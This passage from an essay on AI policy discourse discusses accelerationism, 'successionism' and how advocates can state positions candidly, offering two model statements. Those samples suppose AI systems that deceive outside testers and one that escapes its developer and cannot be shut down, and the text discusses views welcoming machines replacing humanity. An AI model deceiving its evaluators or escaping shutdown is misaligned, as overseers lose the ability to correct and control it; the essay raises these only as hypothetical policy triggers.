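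Andreessen, for example, called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). But his list of patron saints also includes Adam Smith, who had no opinion about AI, so the list isn't evidence that Andreessen shares its members' views on AI. The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes a line from his manifesto about "becoming fully human", which suggests that he isn't indifferent to humanity. A critic can fairly ask him whether he agrees with Verdon about succession, but can't assume the answer. It would be even less fair to attribute Verdon's view to people who only think that existing liability law is enough.

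Accelerationists are not the only people who accept succession. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand the world to it even if people went extinct. Torres complains that the label leaves out a much larger group in Silicon Valley, who reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, to take over from the human species. In Truthdig, Torres counts among this group prominent longtermists, who think that the far future matters enormously and many of whom fear AI. This is a useful warning against treating indifference to humanity as a fault only of accelerationists. But Torres also treats seven ideologies as a single movement, which is the same mistake as answering all safety advocates by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky.

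Some people expect humanity to lose control to AI but don't advocate it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who thinks a benevolent AI will rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. He is resigned to this future, so critics shouldn't count him as a successionist.

### How to state a position

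A speaker on either side can leave little basis for the charge by making the bold claim and the modest one in the same statement. The speaker should name the AI systems the statement covers, so that "AI" can't mean superintelligence in one speech and a chatbot in the next. They should also estimate the risk and acknowledge the policy's downsides, since those are the objection a motte-and-bailey is supposed to avoid. Finally, they should state what evidence would change their mind, and a supporter of a halt should include a condition for lifting it.

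A letter with this kind of candour attracts fewer signatures than a vague one, as the drafters of the AI employees' letter probably knew. Verdon has a point that people throw out probabilities carelessly, but a rough range is fine if it is clear enough for others to notice when the speaker abandons it.

Senator Scott Wiener's remark that "innovation and safety can go hand in hand" is true but vague. An advocate who also wants a conditional halt could say something like this, with their own figures in place of these invented ones:

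> Companies should stop training AI systems that can do most AI research by themselves until outside testers can reliably tell when such a system is deceiving them. I think there is about a 5 percent chance that these systems will wipe out humanity if work continues at full speed, and that two years of safety research would halve that chance. The delay would hold up some medicines, and people would die who might have lived. I would end the halt once testers caught 95 percent of the deceptions that a separate team had planted in test models. Other AI can keep improving. There I want companies only to publish their safety plans, which should help the careful ones win customers.

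Critics can check this with the delay inequality, under which the halt could reduce the future's value by up to about 2.6 percent and still be worthwhile. A two-year delay would reduce that value for people now alive by at most about 1.5 percent, so the halt passes the test if the advocate's estimates are right.

On the other side, the e/acc notes say that letting the free market find the uses of a new technology is much better than "fear-mongering". That doesn't tell anyone which rules the writers would reject, or what they would do if the market got it wrong. An accelerationist could say:

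> Companies should be free to train and sell any AI model, including one that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, without a licence or compulsory test. I put the chance that this wipes out humanity at about 0.1 percent, because I expect AI to improve gradually and show its faults while it is still weak. We will discover some dangers only after they have killed people, and the companies responsible should pay. I would support compulsory tests if an AI system escaped from its developer and nobody could shut it down within a week. I want humans to survive, and I would not call it progress if machines replaced us.

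This reasoning also holds. If the risk is only 0.1 percent, removing it completely would justify a delay of at most about seven weeks, again counting only people now alive. An accelerationist who shares Verdon's post-humanism would have to change the last sentence to "I would call it progress if conscious machines replaced us". That would alienate most audiences, but it would leave no hidden position for critics to expose.
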